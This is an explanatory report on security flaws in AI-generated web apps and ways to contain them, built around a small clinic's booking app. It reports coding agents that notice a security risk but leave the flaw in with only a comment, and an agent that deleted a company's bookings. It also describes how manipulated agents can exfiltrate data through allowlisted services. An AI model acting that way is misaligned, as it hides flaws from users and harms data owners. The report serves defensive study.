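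Zhao estimates that the real number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. He bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and seems to be largely vibe-coded, though only about 20 of its cases show clear traces of AI. The estimate is therefore rough. OpenClaw also accounts for about a quarter of the confirmed cases, so the total depends heavily on how closely researchers have examined one popular program.

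Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the Radar's monthly count rose from 6 cases in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Programmers may have used the tools more, or researchers may have looked harder, so the increase doesn't show that AI-written code became more dangerous. A fair comparison would require knowing how much AI-written code the same projects contain and how many flaws comparable human-written code has, and the Radar measures neither.

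The share of cases attributed to each tool is also misleading. Zhao says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of the detected cases partly because they leave the clearest traces. A tool with no cases on the Radar may just be harder to identify.

Like the CVE catalogue, the Radar misses one-off apps such as the clinic's, and it would miss most of the apps in this section. Zhao says that vulnerabilities like those on the Radar lead to breaches, but the Radar doesn't record whether anyone has exploited them, so an entry isn't evidence of an attack.

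### How often harm follows

One well-documented case is enough to establish that a route to harm exists, even if the person who reported it had something to sell. Wiz used a missing database rule to rewrite a live post on Moltbook, which showed that such a gap is more than a theoretical problem. PocketOS's customers temporarily lost their bookings because of an agent's mistake.

The reported incidents don't show how often people take this route. Ten known thefts would be alarming among a hundred exposed apps but would mean little among a million, and nobody knows how many apps have the same flaws but have had no incident. Researchers also tend to examine apps that are already famous, such as a viral social network or a showcase project. If someone copied the clinic's appointments, the manager might never find out, since copying a table leaves the original unchanged. Even when a company discovers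 an attack, it may not want to admit that an AI system wrote the faulty code. For this reason, Pizzey suspects that such flaws are already widespread, but companies would also report nothing if the flaws were rare.

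## Experiments on making generated apps safer

Deng and colleagues tested whether better instructions, tools and models could each prevent some of the flaws found in their audit of 200 apps. For each flaw, they took the project back to the point just before an AI system had introduced it, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked whether the flaw returned.

### Replaying 70 known flaws

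The researchers chose 70 of their 1,186 flaws, covering seven of the eight failure modes. They left out hallucination, which is hard to reproduce. For each flaw they did the following:

1. They restored the project to its earlier state, or removed only the faulty change if the original update had also altered a lot of other code.
2. They wrote a request for the same feature that did not mention the security problem.
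3. They ran the agent in eight set-ups, three times each, which made 1,680 runs in total.
4. They read the new code and judged whether the same flaw or a similar one had come back.

The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and a short request like one a non-expert would write. It also used a default harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and checks. Each of the other set-ups changed one thing.

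| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| The request asks for code that is ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| The harness includes written guidance on security hardening | 25 | 11.9% |
| The request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| The request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
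| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| The request gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code and adding the security guidance each cut the rate of the flaw by more than half. They differed by only two runs, so neither is clearly better. With the self-check, four more runs avoided the flaw than in the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. Terra did much better than Luna, but Sol did no better than Terra. For these models, adding a few words to the request made more difference than paying for the strongest model.

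Identical runs often gave different results. In 22% of the 560 combinations of flaw and set-up, the flaw returned in some of the three repeats but not in others. No set-up eliminated all 70 flaws, and half of them returned under at least three set-ups. The researchers changed only one thing at a time, so they didn't test whether the production wording and the security guidance would work better together.

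The baseline rate of a quarter can't be applied to new features in general, because every feature in the experiment had already gone wrong once and may be unusually easy to get wrong. However, the researchers looked only for the original flaw, so they may have missed others in the new code. They also don't report how often the requested feature worked, so some of the improvement could have come with more broken features.

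Different remedies seemed to suit different failures. With the production wording, flaws from unstated security rules returned in 4 of 66 runs, compared with 16 without it. But when the original project had contained an insecure instruction, the flaw returned in 3 of 12 runs with the wording and 1 without it. Deng and colleagues suggest that the wording brings out missing requirements but doesn't override an unsafe request. This is plausible, but 12 runs are too few to establish it. The security guidance made no difference to flaws from tasks the agent had put off and forgotten, which returned in 6 of 21 runs with or without it.

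### Why detailed instructions made things worse

Detailed technical instructions raised the rate by 20 percentage points. After reading the records of the runs, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agent followed these instructions more literally and relied less on its own judgment about security.

For example, the clinic's manager might ask the agent to "let staff download the week's bookings", and the agent could infer from "staff" that the download needs a login. She might instead copy a specification from a tutorial for a page at `/export` that returns all bookings from the past seven days as a spreadsheet. If the agent builds exactly this page, it has done what she asked, but anyone who finds the address can download the bookings.

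The explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it separately. The extra detail described how to build the feature and didn't reveal the security problem, so the experiment doesn't show that detailed security instructions are harmful. The researchers advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. That is sensible advice for the manager, who might otherwise assume a more professional-sounding request is safer.

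### Agents that recognize a risk and leave it in

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk. It often added a warning, a recommendation or a code comment instead of fixing the problem, but the clinic's manager doesn't read the code and so wouldn't see a comment there.

Agents can identify many of the flaws in their own code if someone asks. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents programming tasks in real C and C++ projects where similar existing code was insecure. When an agent reproduced the flaw, the researchers asked it whether its new code contained any bugs. GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra identified the specific flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. Without being asked, Opus 5.5 warned the user about 11.8% of its flawed solutions, and the other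 two never did.

This looks much better than the self-check in the replay experiment, but that self-check was part of the original request, whereas Sun and colleagues asked a separate question after the agent had finished. They also asked only about code they knew was flawed, so an agent that always listed several possible bugs would have scored well. They didn't test whether the agents could then fix the flaw without breaking anything else. A separate review is worth trying, but these results don't show how many flaws it would remove.

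When the researchers asked the agents to explain their code, the agents said in about three-quarters of their answers that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Such explanations can be unreliable, but a controlled comparison supports them. Sun and colleagues gave agents the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in whether the similar code was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of its attempts in the secure version and 42% in the insecure one. Across five models, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points.

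The effect was much smaller for web back ends. Insecure programs in neighboring folders reduced the share of working, secure solutions by an average of 3.4 points compared with having no neighbors, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. Those tasks are more like the clinic's app, but the agents did not need to read the neighboring programs, whereas new features in the clinic's app build on old ones. If the first page fetches bookings without checking who is asking, the agent may copy that mistake into the next page, so repairing an old flaw could also prevent new ones.

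Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gaps in code security between secure and insecure projects. A general security reminder reduced but did not eliminate them. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt in the secure C and C++ projects, but in only 68% of attempts in the insecure ones.

### Six apps built twice

*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) compared whole apps, whereas the replay experiment followed individual flaws. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, built six small web apps, including a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard. It built each app twice from the same prompt, with a list of security requirements added at the end the second time.

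The list was the same for all six apps. Its instructions to the agent included checking every user's permission for each resource, denying access by default, keeping secrets out of the code, storing passwords only in scrambled form, and letting the server contact only approved addresses. The clinic's manager could paste such a list into her request without understanding every item.

Each app came from a single prompt, and nobody edited the code. Andročec then examined all 12 with code scanners, automated attacks on the running apps, and manual tests. He reviewed 85 possible flaws and confirmed 75.

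| | Without security requirements | With security requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed findings | 51 | 24 |
| Average per app | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Critical findings | 2 | 0 |
| High-severity findings | 11 | 0 |

Both critical findings came from secrets written into the code, which would have let an attacker forge another user's login or an administrator's session. The apps built without the requirements also stored passwords as plain text in three cases, and one let visitors write files outside the intended folder. Most of the remaining findings in the second set were minor configuration problems. Some came from a setting that Andročec deliberately kept the same in both versions, so they don't affect the difference of 27.

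The second version had fewer findings in all six pairs. If the requirements made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. This is fairly good evidence that the requirements helped with these apps, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect was. Suppose the agent writes a secret into the code in half of its attempts at an app. One attempt will show either a critical flaw or none, and a second could reverse the result. With one attempt per version, there is no way to tell how much of the difference came from the requirements rather than ordinary variation. Several attempts per version would give an average and a range.

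Andročec calls his result a lower bound because he did not adjust his list of requirements to get the best outcome. But he designed the apps to involve the weaknesses in the OWASP Top 10 and took the requirements from the same source, so the list suited the apps unusually well. He also confirmed and rated every finding himself, without a second reviewer.

None of the six apps used the Lovable design in which the browser queries the database directly. The requirement to deny access by default should also help with that design, but the experiment didn't test whether an agent would implement it with correct row-level security rules.

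### Why the hints in SusVibes did less

Results were less encouraging on SusVibes, the benchmark of features that programmers had once written insecurely. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of hint with Claude 4 Sonnet. One named the type of weakness involved in the task, as classified in a standard catalogue. The other gave the agent a long list of weakness types and told it to pick the relevant ones before starting.

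Naming the weakness raised the number of working, secure solutions only slightly, from 22 to 28. Letting the agent choose which weaknesses to consider raised it to 27, but the total number of working solutions, secure or not, fell from 106 to 93. The agent chose about seven weakness types per task and still often missed the right one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may have focused on security and neglected other requirements.

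Andročec suggests that his requirements may have worked better because they were explicit and fairly complete, whereas the SusVibes hints were brief. The content could well matter, because "use parameterized queries" gives the agent a way to prevent an attack on the database, while the attack's name only identifies the threat. But the studies also used different models, tasks and ways of counting flaws, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the content alone.

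They also had different starting points. Andročec's first version did not mention security, while every SusVibes request already included a general reminder for the agent to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the effect of adding a specific hint to that reminder, but not the effect of the reminder itself.

Results from the back-end benchmark *BaxBench* suggest that this matters a great deal. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, cites its published scores for Claude Opus 4.5, which produced working, secure code in 56.1% of tasks with no reminder, 66.1% with a general one, and 68.6% when the prompt named the weaknesses. The general reminder added ten points, and naming the weaknesses added only 2.5 more, close to the 3.3 points it added in SusVibes. Sun and colleagues likewise found that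 a one-line reminder, worded almost exactly like the one in SusVibes, substantially improved standalone back ends from all three models they tested.

The replay experiment also suggests that short instructions can work, even one like "ready for production" that contains no specific security guidance. A short phrase may be enough when the agent has already learned the rule and only needs a cue to apply it. The SusVibes tasks may require more, because the agent has to find out how a large project handles security before it can write the feature safely.

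Farinha tested a much more detailed instruction. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 back ends from *BaxBench* under three conditions, with one attempt at each task:

| Added to the request | Worked | Worked and withstood the attacks | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements selected from a security manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| The weaknesses that the tests would check | 27 | 23 | 85% |

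The manual's requirements made working code more likely to be secure, but they also reduced the amount of working code, so the number of good solutions rose by only one. The baseline solved six tasks that the version with requirements failed. In four of these, the code was stricter than the test allowed. One app required passwords of at least eight characters, so it rejected the test's `pass1`. A real clinic would probably prefer that app. The other two failures were programming errors. Farinha wrote the manual himself, so an independent test would be more convincing.

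To test whether the content explains the difference, researchers would have to build the same apps several times with no security text, with one line and with a full list. The evidence so far supports adding security instructions but gives no good reason to expect one particular wording to work everywhere. Few projects seem to have such instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 files of developers' instructions to coding agents, and only 14.8% of the files mentioned security.

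### Finding the flaws that remain

Since no instruction prevented every flaw, someone still has to look for the rest. In Andročec's study, the main methods found largely different problems:

| What found the flaw | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|
| Code scanners only | 28 |
| Automated tests of the running app only | 24 |
| Manual testing only | 11 |
| More than one method | 12 |

A code scanner can flag a suspicious line without running the app, but it doesn't show how the app behaves online. An automated test sends requests to the running app, but a person who understands the clinic still has to determine who should have access to what.

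Manual testing found the fewest flaws but confirmed the worst one, the secret in the task-management app's code that let an attacker forge any user's login. No scanner identified this flaw as exploitable. The scanners' most serious alert, for an injection flaw, was a false positive, so someone who relied only on their severity ratings would have prioritized a flaw that didn't exist.

Many of the automated findings were minor configuration problems, and a missing setting counts as much in the table as an account takeover, so the counts don't mean that scanners are more useful than people. Manual testing also depends on the tester. Andročec knew which weaknesses each app was likely to have and wrote scripts to look for them, which the clinic's manager couldn't do.

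AI reviewers might give the manager some of this expertise. In the audit of 200 apps, the four AI audits of each app took about 39 minutes of computing time on average, and a platform could reasonably impose that delay before an app goes public. But the audit also relied on later checks to remove false alarms. Without them, the manager would receive a long list of warnings, some of them wrong, and would probably ask the same AI system to fix them all. The audit didn't test whether such fixes make an app safer.

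### Scans before publication

A scan just before publication can catch mistakes that an ordinary code review misses. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. The program worked correctly, but the published package included a debugging file containing the original code. Xie built VibeGuard to detect such packaging mistakes, along with exposed secrets and risky dependencies.

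Xie tested the VibeGuard scanner on eight invented projects, seven with planted problems and one without. It detected every planted type of problem, with two false alarms among 19 detections. It blocked the seven faulty projects and let the clean one through. This is a promising first test, but Xie designed the scanner and planted the problems, and expects it to miss more in real projects. One clean project is too few to show how often VibeGuard would block a safe app. VibeGuard also doesn't check authorization.

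There is little independent evidence on the scans that Lovable and Replit offer. According to Palmer, Lovable's first scan accepted even incorrect access rules. A useful test of today's scans would therefore include otherwise working apps with realistic mistakes, such as a rule that lets every signed-in patient read all the bookings. It would also include correctly protected apps, because a manager who sees too many false warnings may stop reading warnings altogether.

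## What to require before granting access

No scan or instruction removes every flaw, so an app's owner also has to limit what the remaining flaws can reach. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving an AI agent few rights at first, adding more as it proves reliable, and withdrawing them after failures. The agencies behind this joint guidance include those of New Zealand and the UK, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. For generated code, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) similarly advises more review, testing and approval as the risk rises, from a prototype without sensitive data up to a login tool that handles secrets or personal information.

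The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is stricter. According to Security.NL's *VK adviseert tegen gebruik van vibe coding voor gevoelige data en secrets*, the NCSC approves of vibe coding for demonstrations and proofs of concept but advises against it for software that processes sensitive personal data or secrets. The clinic's app processes both. The NCSC adds that the danger comes from leaving out the right safeguards rather than from using AI.

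The table below applies this advice to a small web app in stages, although none of the advice sets out stages for such an app. Each stage keeps the conditions of the earlier ones.

| Stage | Conditions for entry | Proof | Who approves | What sends the app back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, with invented data | No real records, no live keys, a billing limit on paid services | A list of the files and accounts that the tool can reach | The builder | Real data or a live key turns up in the project |
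| Sandbox with an outgoing allowlist | A written list of the services the app needs | Requests to unlisted and internal addresses fail | The builder and whoever runs the sandbox | The app needs a new destination or gets around the block |
| Private preview behind sign-in, with invented data | Access rules on every table, secrets on the server, exact package versions | The app passes the two-account test | A second person who can read the code | A failed test, or a change to logins or access rules |
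| A few users with real data | A separate live system, new keys, spending caps, a backup, lawful grounds for using the data | Someone has restored the backup and practiced disconnecting the app | The person responsible for the data, on the reviewer's written advice | Data reaches the wrong person, or the app sends something nobody can explain |
| Public | A trial with no serious fault left open, request limits, a named maintainer | An outside security test of the live app, and the trial's logs | The same responsible person | A new exposure, a serious flaw in a package, or the loss of the maintainer |

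The proof at each stage is something a person can check, not the AI system's answer when the manager asks whether her app is secure. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that models tend to agree with the user and that their agreement doesn't prove the code is sound.

She also shouldn't be the one who approves the app for real patients, because she can't judge the code and has spent a weekend on it. The news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants a human to be accountable for the decision to deploy an AI agent, its access and the consequences, with these roles settled before the agent connects to real systems. For this app, that person would be the doctor who runs the clinic. The doctor can't read the code either, so an outside programmer has to review it and write down what they tested. Defra, the UK's environment department, requires AI-written code to pass the same security checks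 as hand-written code and tells its developers to review it against the OWASP Top 10. The clinic could ask its programmer to use the same list.

Approval covers only the version the reviewer saw. Shukla and colleagues found that new features can bring new flaws, so any change to logins, access rules or outgoing connections has to go through the tests again with invented data before it reaches patients. Agreeing in advance on what blocks a release saves the clinic from arguing over each finding on launch day. For example, Xie's VibeGuard by default stops publication if it finds any critical or high-severity problem, or more than five medium ones.

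### Limiting who can get in

A new app should be open only to its builder until she deliberately publishes it. Kaspersky's *How to mitigate vibe-coding risks* advises against trusting a platform's default settings, so the manager should check that the app is private by opening its address on a phone that has never logged in.

However, the preview's sign-in protects only the page. The database accepts requests at its own address, so someone who saw the preview once could keep the publishable key and query the database later. The access rules therefore have to be in place before the preview, even though the preview holds only invented patients.

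The rules should deny every request that nobody has specifically permitted. OWASP recommends this for everything except public resources. A forgotten rule then causes an empty calendar, which the manager will notice. In a Supabase project, the reviewer can list the tables that still have row-level security off:

```sql
select tablename
from pg_tables
where schemaname = 'public' and rowsecurity = false;
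```

The list should be empty, but an empty list doesn't show whether the rules on each table are right, so someone still has to test what each person can do.

#### The two-account test

The two-account test checks whether one ordinary user can reach another's data. The manager creates accounts for two invented patients, Ana and Ben, and books an appointment for each. Before anyone runs the test, she writes down what should happen:

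| Request | Signed out | Ben | Ana | Receptionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the free slots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read Ana's booking | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Move or cancel Ana's booking | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Create a booking in Ana's name | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give oneself staff rights | No | No | No | No |

The manager can fill in this table without knowing any code, and nobody else can do it for her, because the right answers depend on how the clinic works.

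Clicking through the app as Ben isn't enough, because the page may simply not show him Ana's booking. The reviewer has to send the requests without the page. This command asks the database for all appointments, using Ben's login token:

```bash
curl "$DATABASE_URL/rest/v1/appointments?select=*" \
  -H "apikey: $PUBLISHABLE_KEY" \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $BEN_TOKEN"
```

The reply should contain only Ben's appointment. If it also contains Ana's, the rule is too loose. If it is empty, either the rule is too strict or something is wrong with the test. Ben needs a booking of his own because, without one, an empty reply caused by a mistyped table name could be mistaken for a working rule.

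When a rule hides a row, Postgres may change nothing and still report no error, so after an attempt to change data, the reviewer should log in as Ana and check that her appointment is still there. The signed-out column is also important because its tests would have caught the reversed login check in the education app that Lovable promoted.

An AI system can turn the table into a program that runs after every change. The reviewer should then deliberately loosen a rule in the test project and check that the program reports a failure. Even a working test covers only the tables and functions that someone thought to include, so it would miss a forgotten export page. It also doesn't check for other kinds of flaws, such as text that runs as code in the receptionist's browser.

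#### Secrets and request limits

Secrets belong in the platform's secret store, where only server code can read them. Irwin (2026) gives beginners this advice in *5 safety practices to know before vibe coding* and tells them to keep keys out of both their prompts and their code.

The manager should also replace every secret before the app receives real data. She may have pasted a key into the chat while fixing an error, or the AI system may have put one in an early version of the code. Deleting a key from the current version leaves it in the project's history. She should create new keys for the live system, cancel the old ones, and try an old key to make sure it fails. Keeping the new keys on the server doesn't prevent misuse if a flaw lets a stranger make the server use them. Deng and colleagues argue that the agent itself should replace default credentials and check that secret files stay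 out of the published code before deployment. That makes sense, since many users don't know about these steps.

Request limits slow down strangers who guess login details or copy data in bulk. Suppose patients log in with a phone number and a four-digit PIN. A program that tries ten PINs per second gets through all 10,000 in about 17 minutes. If the app allows five wrong guesses an hour for each phone number, trying them all takes about 83 days. The limit has to apply to the phone number as well as the visitor's internet address, because an attacker can spread guesses over many addresses. It also has to cover requests that go straight to the database, which a limit in the clinic's server code would miss.

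### Limiting what can get out

An allowlist in the app's own code is weak protection, because a malicious package or a manipulated agent may be able to change it or ignore it. The limit should be outside the program, which usually works like this:

1. The sandbox blocks every direct connection. The app can contact only a proxy, a separate program that forwards requests.
2. The app asks the proxy to connect it to a service, such as the text-message company.
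3. The proxy refuses if the service's name isn't on its list.
4. The proxy looks up the numerical address behind the name and refuses if this address belongs to an internal network.
5. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked.

Blocking direct connections matters because code can ignore a setting that tells the app to use a proxy. Checking the numerical address protects internal pages, including the cloud "metadata" address. The proxy must then connect to the same address it checked. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the domain name could point it at a harmless machine during the check and at an internal one a moment later. Redirects are checked the same way, since the app has to send a new request through the proxy to follow one.

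Makers of coding agents use similar designs. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, introduced in October 2025, allows network access only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI's cloud-based Codex agent has no internet access by default while it works, according to the company's documentation, and users can limit any access they grant to listed sites and read-only requests. The NCSC also recommends blocking connections by default in higher-risk deployments and using allowlists or "service-aware" proxies for the connections an agent needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC warns organizations not to rely only on safeguards built into the model or the agent's software.

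In Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, suggests that AI could maintain the list of addresses an application may contact. AI could help by proposing entries, but a person should approve each one. Otherwise, the agent could add any destination named in a hostile message.

An allowlist's main weakness is that data can still leave through a permitted service. An ordinary proxy can identify the company the app is contacting but can't read the encrypted request, so it can't distinguish the clinic's account from an attacker's account at the same company. Stolen files left Claude Cowork this way. Allowing only read requests doesn't stop data from leaving either, because a web address can carry data.

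A service-aware proxy can offer better protection because it can interpret the requests it forwards. For the clinic's reminders, the app could send the proxy only a booking number. The proxy would look up the patient's phone number, fill in a fixed text, attach the secret key and send the message. A manipulated agent could then trigger an unnecessary reminder, but it couldn't choose the recipient or wording and wouldn't have access to the key. However, someone has to write this proxy and review its code too.

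The manager can't do most of this, and a prompt-to-app platform may not let her restrict outgoing connections. If it doesn't, she can keep anything that needs such a restriction out of the app.

#### Packages and credentials

The build should install exact package versions. In a JavaScript project, `"^2.3.0"` accepts newer releases of the same major version, while `"2.3.0"` accepts only that release. A package may depend on dozens of others, so the project also needs a lockfile, which records the exact version of each. The command `npm ci` installs what the lockfile lists and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's declared dependencies.

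Locking software to fixed versions keeps out malicious releases, but it also keeps out security fixes, and the cryptominer attack apparently began with an outdated copy of Next.js. Someone therefore has to check for fixes regularly and install them deliberately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly recommends keeping an approved list of versions for agents' tools and verifying it regularly.

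For credentials, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends granting access one session at a time, with only the rights that the task needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends it for agents, among other standards. An agent that moves appointments, for example, would get its own account with rights only to the appointments table, and a token that expires after fifteen minutes. If the token leaks into a log, it will probably have expired by the time a stranger finds it.

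A token's name and description don't reliably show what it can do, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Before giving an agent a credential, the reviewer should use the credential to try a few forbidden actions on a test system. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises counting keys, logged-in sessions and permissions to use other accounts, since an agent can misuse any of them.

Short-lived credentials don't stop an agent that a hostile message has already fooled, because the agent can do damage in the fifteen minutes before they expire. They also achieve little if the agent can reach the system that issues new ones.

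#### Spending caps and approvals

A spending cap stops a service when spending reaches a set amount, whereas a billing alert only sends an email, which the manager may not read until morning. If the clinic sends 200 reminders a day at 5 cents each, it normally spends $10 a day. A daily cap of $20 leaves room for a busy day and limits the loss from a leaked key or a loop of retries.

But the reminders stop when the app reaches the cap, so a stranger could stop them deliberately by making the app send messages until the money runs out. Separate caps for separate functions limit the problem, and an alert at $12 gives staff a chance to act before the reminders stop. The clinic can also block messages to countries where it has no patients.

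Actions that can't be undone, such as deleting records, refunding money or writing to a hospital, deserve a person's approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends mandatory approval for some decisions, along with ways to interrupt an agent during a task and reverse its actions afterwards.

However, approval works badly when it becomes routine. Most developers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through, and a receptionist who approves forty changes a day will probably stop reading them too. The clinic should therefore ask for approval rarely and show the actual change, such as "Cancel Ana Ruiz, Tuesday 10:00, and text her", rather than a vague description the receptionist can't check, such as "Tidy up the calendar".

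Making an action reversible is better still. The app can mark a booking as canceled and delete it thirty days later, so a mistaken cancellation takes one click to undo. This doesn't work for messages, because a patient who has read a mistaken cancellation notice may already have made other plans.

### Recovering from a failure

The test system and the live system need separate databases, keys and accounts. If they share a key, an agent that is deleting test bookings can also reach the real ones. The test database should contain only invented patient records.

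The clinic should keep backups where neither the app nor the agent can delete them, preferably in another account. The manager also has to test a backup by restoring last night's copy into an empty project, checking that the number of bookings matches, opening a few of them, and noting how long it took. If the backup runs at two in the morning and someone deletes the table at four in the afternoon, the clinic loses fourteen hours of bookings even if the restoration works. A printed list of the next day's appointments costs almost nothing and would let the clinic open in the morning.

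The clinic's logs need to show which account read or changed which booking. Without a record of reads, the clinic can't tell whether a stranger copied the table. The logs shouldn't contain patients' reasons for visiting or any keys. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises keeping agents from writing to the logs, so that a faulty or manipulated agent can't erase the record of what it did.

Disconnecting the app takes more than unpublishing it. If the browser queries the database directly, the database keeps answering requests after the page has gone. The clinic therefore has to do several things in quick succession:

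1. Turn off outside access to the database.
2. Stop the agent and cancel its credentials.
3. Replace the secret keys, including the text-message key.
4. Unpublish the page, and put up a notice with the clinic's phone number.
5. Save the logs before changing anything else.

The instructions should fit on one sheet of paper, and the receptionist should have practiced them, because the manager may be on vacation when something goes wrong. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also wants organizations to be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting them off from the network and the model that controls them. Disconnection limits further damage but can't bring back data that someone has already copied.

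### Which conditions have experimental support

The official guidance relies mostly on expert judgment. Experiments support some of the conditions, and incidents or the way the software works support others.

| Condition | Support |
|---|---|
| Security requirements in the request | Several experiments, in which flaws became fewer but didn't disappear |
| A scan before publication | A small test of one scanner on invented projects |
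| Request identifiers that the service enforces | Experiments with many models, with large reductions in duplicate actions |
| A person's approval for each action | An experiment in which most people approved dangerous commands |
| Database rules and limited accounts | How databases work |
| The two-account test | Reasoning, and known flaws that it would have caught |
| An outgoing allowlist | Reasoning, with demonstrated ways around it |
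| Short-lived credentials, spending caps | Reasoning |
| Separate test systems and backups | Reasoning, and incidents in which their absence made the loss worse |
| Moving through stages in this order | Expert judgment |

The lack of an experiment matters more in some rows than in others. No trial is needed to show that Postgres blocks deletions from an account without permission to delete, but it is unknown how often beginners and their AI systems set up that account correctly. The order of the stages is less certain. A clinic might do just as well with three stages, or it might skip a slow process and publish in secret.

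### Legal duties in the EU

According to Lawfare, vibe coding's security risks and lack of quality assurance may also create legal risks. If the clinic is in the EU, the most important law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers organizations established in the EU that process personal data, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. It exempts purely personal or household activities, such as using an app to track one's own migraines.

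The clinic decides why and how the app uses patients' data, which makes it the "controller", the party with the main responsibility. The platform, the database host and the text-message company normally act on its behalf as "processors", and the clinic needs a contract with each. The platforms' view that security is the customer's job therefore has some legal basis, although processors also have security duties.

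Several of the GDPR's requirements resemble the conditions for the later stages:

- Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies. Medical care by professionals with a duty of secrecy is one.
- Article 25 requires defaults that don't open personal data to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention.
- Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. Its examples include the ability to restore data after an incident and regular testing of the safeguards.
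- Article 35 requires a written assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Large-scale use of health data is an example, but a single doctor's practice may not count as large-scale.

Article 33 of the GDPR, as adopted, gives the clinic 72 hours after learning of a breach to report it to the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to patients is high, the clinic must also tell them. Accidental data loss counts as a breach, so an agent that deletes thirty real bookings can trigger these duties even though no outsider was involved. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting to the authority to 96 hours and requiring those reports only when the risk is high.

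The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, applies to makers of hardware and software that reach the EU market as commercial products. It entered into force on December 10, 2024. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027. From then on, new products must go on sale with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and manufacturers must provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

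The clinic's booking site is probably outside this law, because the clinic isn't selling it and a website alone generally doesn't count as a product. That would change if the manager turned it into a phone app and sold it to other clinics. She would then be the manufacturer, even if an AI system had written every line, and the online service behind the app would count as part of the product. Medical devices have their own EU rules, which might apply to a tool that calculates treatment intervals but probably not to one that books appointments.

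### The decision for the clinic

The clinic's app should not receive real bookings in the state it was in on Sunday evening. Nobody has read its access rules, tested it with two accounts or restored a backup, and the data includes patients' reasons for seeing a doctor. The manager can keep developing it with invented patients.

The manager could release a smaller version of the app to the public. She would first remove the reason for the visit, which is the most sensitive item, since the receptionist can ask for it by phone. She would also leave out the card deposit, which risks double charges, and the referral links, which risk forged requests. The app would then collect only a name, a phone number and a time. These details are still confidential, because they show that someone is a patient, but a leak would do less harm.

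An outside programmer would then review the access rules, logins and server code, and run the two-account test. If the app passes, the doctor could approve a month's trial with ten consenting patients, while the staff also keep the paper diary. Comparing the diary with the app would reveal lost or duplicate bookings. The app could open to all patients once it has run for a month without serious faults and had an outside security test, and someone has agreed to maintain it.

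The clinic should not give the AI agent access. The agent would read strangers' messages, see patients' records and send text to other people, the combination Willison warns about. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC considers an agent unready if its operator can't understand, monitor or contain its actions, and the clinic can do none of these. The manager could let a model draft replies for the receptionist to send, provided it sees only the message it is answering and has no tools.

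This plan roughly matches Deng and colleagues' advice to treat generated apps as prototypes and not casually expose them to real users. Once a programmer has reviewed the code, the app is no longer vibe-coded in Willison's sense. The plan also removes much of the attraction of vibe coding, since the programmer's time may cost more than a year's subscription to a booking product. If the clinic can't find or afford a reviewer, it should buy the product.

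Most of these conditions would be pointless for a page that shows only the clinic's opening hours, address and phone number. Such a page has no accounts to test, no database to protect and no keys to replace. The manager could put it online the same evening and, if someone deleted it, publish it again from a copy. Kaspersky similarly contrasts a website of three plain pages with an online store's loyalty program.

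She should still protect the account that publishes the page, because a stranger who got into it could change the phone number and answer the clinic's calls. Someone should also check that the page's code contains no leftover key or staff list and loads no programs from other sites. If she later adds a box where patients can leave a message, the page will collect personal data, so she will have to go back to using invented patients and take the page through the stages like any other app.
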